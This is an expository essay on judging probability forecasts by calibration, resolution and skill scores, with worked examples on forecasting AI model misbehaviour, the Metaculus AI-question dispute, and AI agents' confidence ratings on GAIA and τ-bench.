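The procedure doesn't use any information about clouds or seasons. An unused number has a total of zero, so the forecaster begins by working through the unused numbers in any order. Foster and Hart suggest calling the procedure "backcasting", because it repairs the past record and predicts nothing. Someone who forecast a model's misbehaviour scenario by scenario, and saw each result before making the next forecast, could become calibrated this way without reading any of the scenarios.

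They also suggest that this might explain why good calibration is so common in election forecasting and forecasting tournaments. At FiveThirtyEight, an American site that forecast elections and sport, events given a 10% chance happened 9% of the time, over 107,962 forecasts. Foster and Hart don't claim that anyone there was hedging deliberately, only that good calibration shouldn't surprise us when it is easy to achieve. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibeating Made Simple*, go further and conclude that calibration alone cannot distinguish expertise from an uninformative procedure.

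### Calibeating

A forecaster who knows something about the weather would do worse by switching to the hedging procedure, because it ignores that knowledge. Foster and Hart therefore ask whether a forecaster can gain calibration without losing expertise. This is easy once the outcomes are known, because recalibrating the forecasts removes the miscalibration term without changing the sorting.

Their main result is a rule that does almost as well without hindsight. It replaces each forecast with the frequency of the event on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave that same forecast. They call this "calibeating" because it beats the forecaster by the amount of the forecaster's miscalibration.

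Suppose a third forecaster in the place with alternating weather says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days. These forecasts sort the days perfectly, but each is 25 points off, so the Brier score is 0.0625, all of it due to miscalibration. The rule has no earlier occasions to use on the first two days, so assume it keeps the original forecasts for those days.

| Day | Weather | Original forecast | Corrected forecast |
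|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rain | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | Dry | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | Rain | 75% | 100% |
| 4 | Dry | 25% | 0% |
| 5 | Rain | 75% | 100% |

From the third day on, the corrected forecasts are perfect. After 100 days their Brier score is 0.00125.

The general guarantee comes from an identity about averages. Consider the n cases that received one particular forecast. Write yᵢ for the outcome of the ith case, fᵢ for the frequency of the event among the cases before it, and o for the final frequency among all n. Then

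Σᵢ (yᵢ − o)² = Σᵢ (1 − 1/i)(yᵢ − fᵢ)²

The left side is the total squared error of someone who knew the final frequency all along. The right side is the total squared error of the running frequency, except that the ith error counts for slightly less, by a fraction 1/i. No squared error exceeds 1, so the running frequency costs at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n more than hindsight, and this sum is no larger than ln n + 1. Adding up over K different forecasts and dividing by the number of cases, N, gives

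Brier score of corrected forecasts ≤ refinement score of original forecasts + K(ln N + 1)/N

This holds for every sequence of forecasts and outcomes, even if an opponent picks both. It also needs no randomness, since the corrected forecasts only have to match the original forecaster's refinement score and don't have to be calibrated themselves.

The rule would help forecaster C from the earlier example, who said 90% for the 25 dangerous scenarios and 30% for the other 75. If the 100 scenarios came in random order, with the result of each known before the next, the corrected forecasts would score 0.124 on average. C's original score was 0.17 and B's was 0.107, so the correction would close nearly three quarters of the gap between them. Forecaster A said 20% every time, which was already the right frequency. The same rule would worsen A's score from 0.16 to about 0.17, because the running frequency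 is unreliable at first and A has no miscalibration to remove.

This applies, one forecast at a time, the meteorologists' point that correcting forecasts afterward can repair their calibration but not their resolution. Foster and Hart's 2021 paper gives a statistician's version of the point. Finding that the ratio of two variables predicts an outcome much better than the existing model is a scientific discovery, and nobody blames the people who missed it. But if tripling the model's forecasts would have improved them, people ask whether its makers checked their results.

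The rule uses only which cases received the same forecast, not the forecast's numerical value. Foster and Hart note that the original forecast could just as well be "a nice day" or "a red day". If an evaluator reads test scenarios and marks some as worrying, the rule can therefore turn those marks into forecasts, even if the evaluator gives no probabilities.

The rule needs each forecast value to recur many times if it is to match the refinement score. Suppose a forecaster uses every value exactly twice, and the first day with each value is dry and the second is wet. The refinement score is 0.25. But the rule forecasts 0% on each second day, because the only earlier day with that value was dry, and it then rains, so the rule's score is at least 0.5. If every forecast is different, the refinement score is zero, and matching it would require perfect foresight.

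Several papers from 2026 extend the result. Chen and colleagues show that calibeating is equivalent to a standard machine learning problem, doing nearly as well as the best constant forecast. Running a separate copy of any good learner for that problem on each group of cases that share a forecast is enough to calibeat the forecaster. This also works for other proper scores. When beating several forecasters at once, the extra loss under the Brier score grows only with the logarithm of their number. Fichtl, Guzmán and Mehta (2026), in *Calibeating for General Proper Losses*, independently found the same connection and give a single procedure that works for the Brier score, the logarithmic score and many others at the same time.

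Other extensions also make the corrected forecasts calibrated. *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2026) gives a method that can bring the average calibration gap down to ε, and the Brier score to within ε² of the original refinement score, in roughly 1/ε³ rounds. This holds if the original forecaster uses only about 1/ε different forecast values. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes about 1,000 rounds, and reaching 0.05 takes about 8,000.

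In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart consider new forecasts that are calibrated within every combination of old and new forecast. People who act on these forecasts can ignore the original forecaster and do no worse, whatever their costs and losses. This is the closest the theory comes to satisfying both camps, because users can take the new forecasts at face value and still get all the original forecaster's expertise.

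### When calibration is not free

The hedging procedure needs an outcome after every forecast. If a developer's staff forecast twenty behaviours of a new model before any test results arrive, their running totals are all zero, so the procedure would let them give any number for each behaviour. If their forecasts are still calibrated, they were either lucky or knew something, even if it was only how often such behaviours occur. Foster and Vohra's theorem is therefore no reason to dismiss such a record.

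Even with feedback, the guarantees are weak until a forecaster has made many forecasts. Under Foster and Vohra's classical bound, the total calibration error over T forecasts grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the average gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/T^(1/3). Ignoring constant factors, that bound is 0.1 after 1,000 forecasts and 0.01 after a million. The exponent stood for more than two decades until *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024) proved that a slightly smaller one is possible, without specifying its value. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gives the first explicit value, 0.6629 instead of 0.6667, which would lower the bound on the average gap after a million forecasts from 0.01 to 0.0095.

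*Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* also proves that such improvements have a limit, because some sequences of outcomes force a total error of order T^0.544 on any forecaster. This rate describes long runs and is only a rough guide to short ones, but for twenty forecasts it would correspond to an average gap of about 0.25. C's expected calibration error was also 0.25, so a guarantee of that size would be of little use.

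The random procedure also works only if the outcome can't depend on the number drawn, so it can fail when people act on the forecasts. If a developer reads the forecasts and fixes every behaviour that was given a chance of 50% or more, none of those behaviours will occur, and all those forecasts will look far too high, much as in Dawid and Oakes's argument. Foster and Hart's deterministic rules for smoothed calibration still work when outcomes depend on the forecasts, but they too need feedback and many rounds.

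So the claim that anyone can be calibrated holds for long series of forecasts with prompt feedback, such as daily weather forecasts or a large batch of test scenarios scored one at a time, but not for a handful of forecasts about the next model. Good calibration on those few forecasts is some evidence of knowledge, though the forecaster may know only a base rate, as A does.

### Sorting without the right labels

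The argument for resolution also depends on somebody correcting the labels before anyone relies on them. Until then, good sorting can be useless or harmful, as it was for C's user, who paid more than someone who relied on the base rate. Foster and Hart accept that calibration is useful, even though it is a poor test of expertise. They give the example of a traveller who hears the weather forecast in a new city. The locals know from experience which forecasts mean they should carry an umbrella, but the traveller has to take the number at face value. Most people who read a forecast about a new AI model have to do the same.

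Even experienced users can misread forecasts when the labels change. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose old sales-forecasting model was not calibrated, so the team that ordered stock had learned to order more than the model forecast. When the retailer switched to a neural network that was calibrated and much more accurate, it lost money until the team stopped correcting for the old model's errors.

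A correction can go out of date even if the forecaster doesn't change. The right replacement for "70%" may be 40% this year and 60% next year. Calibeating's guarantee still holds when the frequencies drift, but it compares calibeating with the best fixed relabelling over the whole period, which may itself be poor if the right labels change a lot. Calibeating also can't learn new labels for a new model until there are outcomes from that model.

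### What relabelling bought in practice

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments that measure the performance of forecasting bots, which are AI systems that answer questions about future events. Wilson and Bash of Metaculus report that 34 bot makers competed on 424 questions in the first quarter of 2025. In the next quarter, Metaculus also entered 42 bots of its own, which used the same prompt but different language models.

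Metaculus recalibrated the bots' forecasts from both quarters with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve. The method converts each probability into log-odds, multiplies by one fitted number, adds another and converts back. For example, if the multiplier is 0.5 and the added number is 0, a forecast of 90% becomes 75% and a forecast of 10% becomes 25%. As long as the multiplier is positive, the forecasts stay in the same order and equal forecasts stay equal, so neither the AUROC nor the resolution changes, and any gain must come from better calibration.

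The average Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by only 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The first gain is about a quarter of what C could gain from relabelling, and is what one would expect if every forecast had been about 13 percentage points off.

By a rough comparison, the 0.016 gain from fitting two numbers to a record of past forecasts equals about a year of progress in the underlying models. On ForecastBench, a separate benchmark with different questions, the best language models were improving by about 0.016 a year as of October 2025. The bots have improved a great deal since then, so the gain available today may be different. Metaculus reports that its team of professional forecasters beat the best bots by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 but by only 1.25 in the spring of 2026, too small a lead to rule out chance.

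The result supports both sides to some extent. The bots' probabilities were wrong by enough to matter to anyone who took them at face value, but correcting them took only a standard formula and a set of questions with known outcomes. A forecaster can gain from this correction only once. Any further improvement has to come from better separating events that will happen from those that won't, which can improve the Brier score by up to 0.25 when half the events happen.

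## The case for judging the whole score against a baseline

A third view is that forecasts should be judged by whether they lead to better decisions than a simple alternative, such as always giving the base rate. The forecaster doesn't have to show calibration or resolution separately. Good resolution can make up for poor calibration, as it did for Pohle's forecaster with the noisy reading, provided that the total score beats the alternative. The comparison requires choosing a score and a baseline, and either choice can reverse the verdict.

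### Skill scores

Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, write the Brier skill score as

skill = 1 − (Brier score of the forecasts) / (Brier score of the baseline)

Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1, forecasts that only match the baseline have a skill of 0, and worse forecasts have negative skill. If the baseline is the base rate of the same cases, its Brier score is the uncertainty term. Murphy's decomposition then gives

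skill = (resolution − miscalibration) / uncertainty

So a forecaster beats the base rate exactly when resolution exceeds miscalibration. The results for the three forecasters of the 100 test scenarios are as follows.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Skill against 20% | Skill against 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.107 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.17 | −0.06 | 0.32 |

C looks fairly skilful compared with someone who knows nothing about the model, but does slightly worse than someone who knows only how often it misbehaves.

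Jolliffe and Stephenson call a score equitable if it gives every uninformed forecast the same result, which would leave only one baseline to beat. They prove that no proper score that averages over separate forecasts is equitable. Under a strictly proper score, always forecasting the base rate beats always forecasting any other number, so uninformed forecasts don't all score the same.

They advise requiring a forecaster to beat the best unskilled forecast, which under the Brier score is a constant. Random guesses are easier to beat, since someone who picks probabilities uniformly between 0 and 100% scores 0.33 on average. Weather forecasters also use persistence as a baseline, predicting that tomorrow will be like today. The equivalent for a new AI model is to predict the previous model's rate.

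If evaluators calculate the base rate from the same cases they are scoring, the divisor in the skill score depends on the outcomes. The same error then lowers the score more in some samples than in others, and forecasters can sometimes gain by reporting probabilities that differ from what they believe. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that the skill score is then proper only in the limit of large samples. If the base rate comes from earlier data, the divisor is fixed and the problem disappears.

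### An early argument from the alignment field

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment research, argued for a single score in *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, an essay from the 2000s. In its main example, two people answer ten yes-or-no questions. One knows nothing about the subject and says 50% every time. The other gives 90% to the answer they favour each time and is wrong twice.

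The ignorant person, who said 50% each time, is perfectly calibrated, and the other, who said 90% and was right eight times out of ten, is overconfident. But the overconfident person gave the actual sequence of ten answers a probability of 0.9⁸ × 0.1² = 0.0043, more than four times the ignorant person's 0.5¹⁰ = 0.001. Yudkowsky concludes that calibration is only one component of the score and calls the other discrimination. Better calibration also improves the score, since saying 80% instead of 90% would have raised the probability to 0.0067. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks the three sets of answers in the same order, with 0.25 for 50%, 0.17 for 90% and 0.16 for 80%.

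Yudkowsky prefers the logarithmic score to squared error because its total doesn't depend on how one divides up the events. Scoring two forecasts separately and adding the results gives the same total as scoring the probability of both events together, since log(p × q) = log p + log q. That is a reasonable mathematical preference, but the choice of score also determines which decisions count most.

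### Losses at each decision threshold

Set the loss in Richardson's cost-loss model at 1, so that the cost of the precaution equals the user's threshold, θ. Somebody who knew the outcomes would take the precaution only when the event was going to happen. Compared with that person, a user loses

- θ by taking the precaution when the event doesn't happen,
- 1 − θ by not taking it when the event does happen,
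- nothing otherwise.

Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, proposed plotting the average of this loss against θ and named the plot a Murphy diagram. Each forecaster's line on it is a Murphy curve. These are some points on the curves for A, B and C, given as totals over the 100 scenarios.

| Threshold | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 5.5 | 8 |
| 25% | 15 | 6.25 | 20 |
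| 40% | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| 50% | 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 75% | 5 | 5 | 8.75 |

Whether A or C is the better forecaster depends on the user's threshold. C's forecasts lead to smaller losses at thresholds between 30% and 60%. A's lead to smaller losses between 20% and 30% and between 60% and 90%. The two are equal at all other thresholds. B is at least as good as both at every threshold.

The Brier score is twice the area under the curve, so it gives every threshold equal weight. Ehm and colleagues show that, apart from technical exceptions, every proper score is a weighted total of the losses at individual thresholds, so choosing a proper score means choosing how much each kind of user matters. The logarithmic score weights a threshold θ in proportion to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. An evaluator worried about releasing a model that might do serious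 damage could put most of the weight on low thresholds and still have a proper score.

A forecaster whose curve is never above another's does at least as well under every proper score and for every user. B's curve is never above A's or C's. If two curves cross, which forecaster is better depends on the score and the user.

*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares forecasts from a contest to predict solar flares a day ahead. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts were better calibrated than Trinity College Dublin's, with a miscalibration term of 0.007 against 0.034, but Dublin's had more resolution, 0.052 against 0.035. The Korean forecasts had a slightly better Brier score, 0.184 against 0.193, and smaller losses at thresholds above 50%, while Dublin's had smaller losses at thresholds up to about 30%. The Korean forecasts' logarithmic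 score was infinitely bad because at least one forecast gave zero probability to the outcome that occurred. A user who wanted to act on small risks would have been right to choose Dublin's forecasts, despite their worse calibration and Brier score.

The same thing can happen with forecasts of when an event will occur. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) compares two invented forecasters, OptimisticOmar and PessimisticPenny. Omar does better on average for users whose decision thresholds run up to six months, but Penny does better when they run up to twelve.

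### Beating the base rate for every user

A forecaster can beat the base rate on the Brier score and still leave some users worse off than the base rate would. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) construct a case in which half the events happen and the forecaster always says 0% or 100%, and is right 80% of the time. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, against 0.25 for the base rate.

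A user with a threshold of 10% who relied on the base rate of 50% would always take the precaution and waste 0.1 in half the cases, for an average loss of 0.05. With these forecasts, the same user would waste 0.1 in a tenth of cases and suffer an avoidable loss of 0.9 in another tenth, for an average loss of 0.10. The forecasts are more accurate than the base rate, but they double this user's average loss.

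Kleinberg and colleagues prove that choosing a different score can't solve the problem. For any bounded proper score, they can build forecasts that do no worse than the base rate on that score but much worse than the base rate on another. Foster and Hart find a similar limit to calibeating, their method of correcting someone else's forecasts. A correction that removes the penalty for miscalibration under the Brier score doesn't necessarily remove it under other proper scores.

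Kleinberg and colleagues therefore measure U-calibration error, the most that any user with bounded stakes could have lost by following the forecasts instead of the base rate. For decisions about a single precaution, it is enough to find the threshold where the forecaster's Murphy curve rises furthest above that of the base rate. C's worst threshold is just below 30%, where its average loss per scenario is 0.24, compared with 0.14 for A. That gap of 0.10 is ten times the difference between the Brier scores of A and C. B's curve never rises above A's.

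In this form, the third view protects people who take forecasts at face value. Calibrated forecasts always pass the test, but some miscalibrated forecasts pass too. Suppose that half the events happen and a forecaster moves each forecast very slightly from 50% towards the right answer, using a different number every time. Each number then appears only once, so the forecasts are badly miscalibrated on the strict definition, but nobody could do worse by following them than by assuming 50%.

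The test is also easier to pass over a short run of forecasts. Kleinberg and colleagues give a procedure whose average U-calibration error shrinks like 1/√T over T forecasts, even when an opponent chooses the outcomes. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 0.03 after 1,000 forecasts, compared with 0.1 for Foster and Vohra's bound on ordinary calibration error.

### The dispute over Metaculus's AI forecasts

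A dispute about forecasts on Metaculus shows how much the baseline can matter. In July 2021, Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, analysed 41 questions about whether an AI development would happen by a given date. He used the community prediction, the median of the users' forecasts, from a quarter of the way through each question's life. Its Brier score was 0.2027. Perfectly calibrated forecasts would have had an expected score of 0.2032, so the crowd seemed to know roughly how uncertain it was.

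Eleven of the 41 developments happened. Someone who gave each a probability of 11/41, or 27%, would have scored 0.268 × 0.732 = 0.196, slightly better than the crowd. The crowd's skill is 0.19 against a constant 50% but −0.03 against the base rate.

The match between 0.2027 and 0.2032 is also weaker evidence of calibration than it looks. The expected score is the average of p(1 − p), and subtracting it from the actual score leaves

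actual − expected = average of (y − p)(1 − 2p)

When events happen less often than the forecasts imply, the score is lower than expected for forecasts below 50% and higher than expected for forecasts above 50%. The two effects can cancel, and here they nearly did. The forecasts implied that 17.48 of the developments would happen, 6 or 7 more than did. Dillon put the chance that 11 or fewer would happen at 2.5% if the forecasts were right and the questions independent, but warned that general progress in AI probably affects many of the questions at once.

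Dillon's totals show that the crowd had some knowledge of which developments would happen. Its average forecast was 54% for the 11 that happened and 39% for the 30 that didn't. To derive these figures, p is the forecast for a development, and y is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. The average of p was 17.48/41 = 0.426 and the average of p(1 − p) was 0.2032, so the average of p² was 0.223. The Brier score equals the average of p², minus twice the average of p × y, plus the base rate, so the average of p × y was 0.144. Dividing that by the base rate gives 54%, and the remaining forecasts average 39%.

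So the crowd did tell the two groups apart to some extent, but its forecasts were too high by an average of 16 percentage points. Lowering every forecast by that amount would have brought its score down to about 0.178, better than the base rate's 0.196. The comparison is fair because both figures use hindsight about how many of the 41 developments happened. With so few questions, though, some of the difference may be luck.

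The public argument began in March 2023, when Grilo reported in *Exploring Metaculus’ community predictions* (2023) that the community prediction scored 0.126 on all Metaculus questions but 0.237 on those in the "artificial intelligence" category, a score Grilo described as close to random. Grilo also compared that score with a baseline set in hindsight. In Grilo's sample, 36.5% of the yes-or-no questions in the category had resolved yes, so always forecasting 36.5% would have scored 0.232.

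Metaculus replied with an analysis of all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions in its AI categories. The community prediction scored 0.207. The Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to users with good records and makes the combined forecast more extreme, scored 0.182. Metaculus argued that a person with no idea should say 50% and would score 0.25, so 0.207 was far better than chance. It also pointed out that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores worse than 0.207 on a question whose true probability is between 30% and 70%.

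To support this, Metaculus ran a simulation in which it assumed that each question would resolve yes with a probability equal to its average community prediction. It drew a random set of answers, scored the forecasts against them, and repeated this many times. Nearly a quarter of the simulated scores were worse than 0.207. Metaculus concluded that it could not rule out perfect calibration from the data, and that it was therefore wrong to call the forecasts near chance.

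That conclusion doesn't follow, because the simulation tests calibration, not skill. Someone who said 50% on all 64 questions would score 0.25 in every simulation and in reality, and so would pass perfectly. Forecaster A, who always says 20%, would also pass. The simulation isn't a reliable test of calibration either, because it compares the actual score with the expected one, and Dillon's 41 questions show that this comparison can miss a large overestimate.

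Metaculus didn't report how many of the 64 questions resolved yes. If 29% did, forecasting 29% on every question would have scored 0.207, the same as the community. If fewer did, forecasting the base rate every time would have scored better than the community, and if the share was closer to half, it would have scored worse. Metaculus therefore showed that the community did better than someone who always says 50%, but not that it did better than someone who knows only the base rate.

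### A base rate from earlier questions

The best reply on Metaculus's behalf is that nobody knew the base rate when the questions opened. Grilo (2023), in *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*, tested this a few weeks later with a baseline that forecasters could have worked out in advance. For each new question, Grilo took the earlier questions that shared a category with it and had already resolved, and applied Laplace's rule of succession:

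forecast = (1 + number resolved yes) / (2 + number resolved)

For example, if 3 of 8 earlier questions had resolved yes, the rule's forecast would be 40%. The rule scored 0.248 on 56 AI questions, hardly better than always forecasting 50%. On a slightly larger set of 64, the community prediction scored 0.210 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.160. With the rule as the baseline, their skill scores are about 0.15 and 0.35.

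Those figures slightly overstate the crowd's advantage because they average over the whole life of each question. Users can update their forecasts as news comes in, while the rule's forecast stays fixed. A tenth of the way through each question's life, the community prediction scored 0.226 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.182, for skills of 0.09 and 0.27. Both still beat the rule, but the community prediction does so by much less.

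Over all 1,372 questions Grilo examined, the rule scored 0.247. About 34% of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions had resolved yes, and a forecaster who knew that from the start would have done better, scoring about 0.224. One possible reason for the gap is that a question about whether something will happen by a certain date can resolve early only if it happens, so the share of yes answers among questions that have already resolved would be too high.

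It would be unfair to conclude that the crowd had no skill just because it scored worse than a base rate nobody knew. But 50% is a sensible forecast only for someone who knows nothing about how Metaculus chooses its questions. Grilo notes that almost all of them are about whether something will happen by a deadline. A regular user can learn that most such things don't happen in time, and a 50% baseline gives forecasters credit for that knowledge, which makes their insight into AI look greater than it was.

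According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, its Baseline score is a rescaled logarithmic score that gives 0 to a forecast of 50% and 100 to a perfect one. If 34% of questions resolve yes, someone who always says 34% will average about 7.5 points without reading any of them. Metaculus calls the 50% baseline "pretty easy to beat". It also calculates a Peer score, which compares each forecaster with the others on the same question. This corrects for easy questions but can't show whether the whole crowd has any skill, because the Peer scores on each question add up to zero.

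Questions about quantities have an even more arbitrary baseline. Metaculus's baseline treats every value in a question's permitted range as equally likely, so it is easier to beat when the question writer chooses a wider range. In its 2023 reply, Metaculus reported an average error of 0.096 on 88 such AI questions, against 0.172 for the flat baseline, using a measure that averages the Brier score over every possible cut-off. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, found a smaller advantage in a tournament on AI progress that it had commissioned from Metaculus. About 70% of the final forecasts on 69 resolved questions beat the flat baseline, and Open Philanthropy's report concluded that Metaculus had narrowly beaten chance.

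### Changing the wording

Another difficulty with using the base rate is that it depends on the wording of the questions. "Will the model misbehave?" and "Will the model behave properly?" are equivalent, and a forecast of 20% on one has the same squared error as a forecast of 80% on the other. Reversing every question leaves the uncertainty and resolution terms unchanged too, because a base rate of 80% has the same variance as one of 20%. But reversing only some of the questions changes the base rate, and therefore both terms.

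Forecaster A said 20% for all 100 scenarios. Suppose the evaluators reverse the question for 50 of them, chosen so that the model misbehaved in 10. The answer is now yes for 40 of the reversed questions and 10 of the others, so the base rate is 50%. A's forecasts become 80% for the reversed questions and stay at 20% for the rest, and both are still calibrated.

| | Original wording | Half reversed |
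|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 50% |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.09 |
| Uncertainty | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Skill against the base rate | 0 | 0.36 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.8 |

A knows no more than before but now has more resolution than B had with the original wording. A's forecasts only distinguish the questions the evaluators reversed from the ones they didn't.

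Reversing questions can also hide a bias. Suppose a forecaster says 70% for half the questions and 30% for the other half, and the events happen in 60% and 20% of cases. Every forecast is 10 points too high. If someone reverses half the questions in each group, the new 70% group will contain equal numbers of questions with frequencies of 60% and 80%. These average 70%, so the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated. The Brier score is 0.21 before and after the reversal, but the miscalibration term falls from 0.01 to 0.

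Three of the Metaculus questions asked whether something would not happen, and Dillon reversed them so that yes always meant the development occurred. The overestimate of 16 points was visible partly because yes had the same meaning in every question. If Metaculus had phrased nine more of the unfulfilled developments in the negative, 20 of the 41 answers would have been yes and the base rate would have scored 0.25. The crowd's skill would have risen from −0.03 to 0.19 without any change in the forecasters' beliefs.

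The strongest argument for a 50% baseline is that it is the only constant forecast whose score stays the same however the questions are worded. Yudkowsky's essay defines calibration with the same symmetry, counting every question twice, once for yes and once for no, so exactly half of the answers are always correct.

A baseline can keep its information about base rates when questions are reworded if it assigns a probability to events rather than the same number to every question. For example, a baseline that gives each development a 27% chance of happening forecasts 73% when a question asks whether the development will fail to happen. The baseline's score then stays at 0.196, and the crowd's skill stays at −0.03, however Metaculus phrases the questions.

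Forecasts of how a model will behave are easier to handle, because evaluators can agree beforehand to always code misbehaviour as 1. They can then take the baseline from earlier tests and publish it before results come in, which also keeps the skill score proper.

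## Whether the two come apart when models predict their own success

The choice between the three views matters in practice only if a forecaster can improve in calibration without improving in discrimination, or the reverse. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers ask AI models how likely they are to succeed at a task, or to have succeeded at one they have just finished. The model is therefore the forecaster, and the event is success rather than misbehaviour. These experiments show how calibration and discrimination vary as forecasters change, but they don't measure how well human scientists forecast what models will do.

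### Agents that rate their finished work

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models (14 in the February preprint) released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model worked as an agent, able to use tools and take many steps on its own. The tests included 165 questions from the GAIA benchmark, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. They also included airline customer service tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

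After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100, with the record of its work still in view. They chose this method over training a separate predictor because anyone who uses a commercial model can use it. They calculated the ECE, AUROC and Brier score of these ratings.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench too, but on GAIA it stayed about the same, and in some of the newest models it got worse. The group publishes its scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* website. The figures below come from the site's *Benchmark* page for GAIA and its τ-bench pages for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

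| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.2 | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | GAIA | 12.9% | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.2 | GAIA | 33.2% | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.12 | 0.76 |

On τ-bench, calibration and resolution both improved from each model to the next. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 was better calibrated than GPT-5.2 but slightly worse at telling its successes from its failures. Its AUROC was 0.04 lower, which could be chance. The result for the most accurate agent on GAIA is harder to dismiss. That agent succeeded 79.2% of the time but had an AUROC of 0.57, the lowest of the 15 agents.

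Calibration and AUROC can diverge. If an overconfident model lowers its confidence by the same amount on every task, its calibration can improve, but its AUROC stays the same. To raise its AUROC, the model has to become more confident on tasks it gets right relative to tasks it gets wrong, which requires information about the individual tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that such information is easier to get on τ-bench than in open-ended web searches, because the customer's replies may show whether the task is going well. That might explain why discrimination improved only on τ-bench. But even GPT-5.5 had a slightly lower AUROC on τ-bench than on GAIA. The two older models had scored close to chance or below it on τ-bench, so there was more room for improvement there.

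### What rising accuracy does by itself

Accuracy rose sharply over the same period, and that alone can change both measures. Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of accuracy, but ECE depends on it. Suppose an agent gives 90% confidence on 50 easy tasks and 60% on 50 hard ones. Two possible successors solve more of the tasks but keep the same confidence on each task.

| Version | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
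|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 10 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Successor 1 | 45 | 30 | 75% | 0 | 0.70 |
| Successor 2 | 50 | 25 | 75% | 0.10 | 0.83 |

The original was overconfident, so the ECE falls in both cases as accuracy rises toward confidence. The AUROC falls for Successor 1, which solves most of the hard tasks, because a rating of 60% is now a weaker sign of failure. It rises slightly for Successor 2, which never fails on a task it rates at 90%, because its ratings now separate successes from failures a little better. The pattern on GAIA, better calibration with flat or worse discrimination, could therefore appear even if the models' confidence had not changed.

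The published scores suggest that much of the improvement in calibration on τ-bench came from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence. If an agent is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues report severe overconfidence in all the agents on τ-bench, so adding ECE to accuracy should give roughly the average confidence. This sum is 88% for Claude 3 Haiku, and it is no lower for the much better calibrated GPT-5.2 (88%) and GPT-5.5 (91%).

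The same sum for GAIA gives 75% for Claude 3 Haiku, 52% for GPT-5.2 and 75% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was about as confident as Claude 3 Haiku but was right five times as often. Rabanser and colleagues infer that training after the initial stage is getting better at reducing overconfidence. The results for these three models give little support for that, though it may be true of other models.

Somebody who takes a rating of 90% at face value will still be misled less often by GPT-5.5 than by Claude 3 Haiku. But calibration gained through higher accuracy lasts only while accuracy stays high, and an agent that kept the same confidence on harder tasks would become overconfident again. For an underconfident agent, higher accuracy with unchanged confidence makes the ECE worse. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only agent that was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

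If an agent always reports 100% confidence, its ECE and Brier score both equal its failure rate, so both improve whenever accuracy does, while its AUROC stays at 0.5. In Princeton's averages over the two benchmarks, the most accurate agent succeeds 80.0% of the time and has an ECE of 0.20, a Brier score of 0.19 and an AUROC of 0.54. Always reporting 100% would have given it 0.20, 0.20 and 0.5. Its ratings barely help users distinguish its successes from its failures, and they overstate how often it succeeds.

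A low calibration error doesn't always come from high accuracy. The best-calibrated agent on GAIA had an ECE of 0.03 at an accuracy of 68.5%. Forecasting a 100% chance of success on every task would have given an ECE of 0.315. The agent's AUROC was 0.80, tied with GPT-5.2 for the highest on the benchmark.

Comparing each agent's Brier score with its own base rate removes most of the advantage that accuracy gives. On GAIA, only the best-calibrated agent and GPT-5.5 clearly beat a forecaster who knew only the agent's overall success rate. GPT-5.2 roughly matched that forecaster, and the other 12 agents did worse. Yet 14 of the 15 had an AUROC above 0.6. Most of them resembled forecaster C, who sorted the cases usefully but gave the wrong probabilities.

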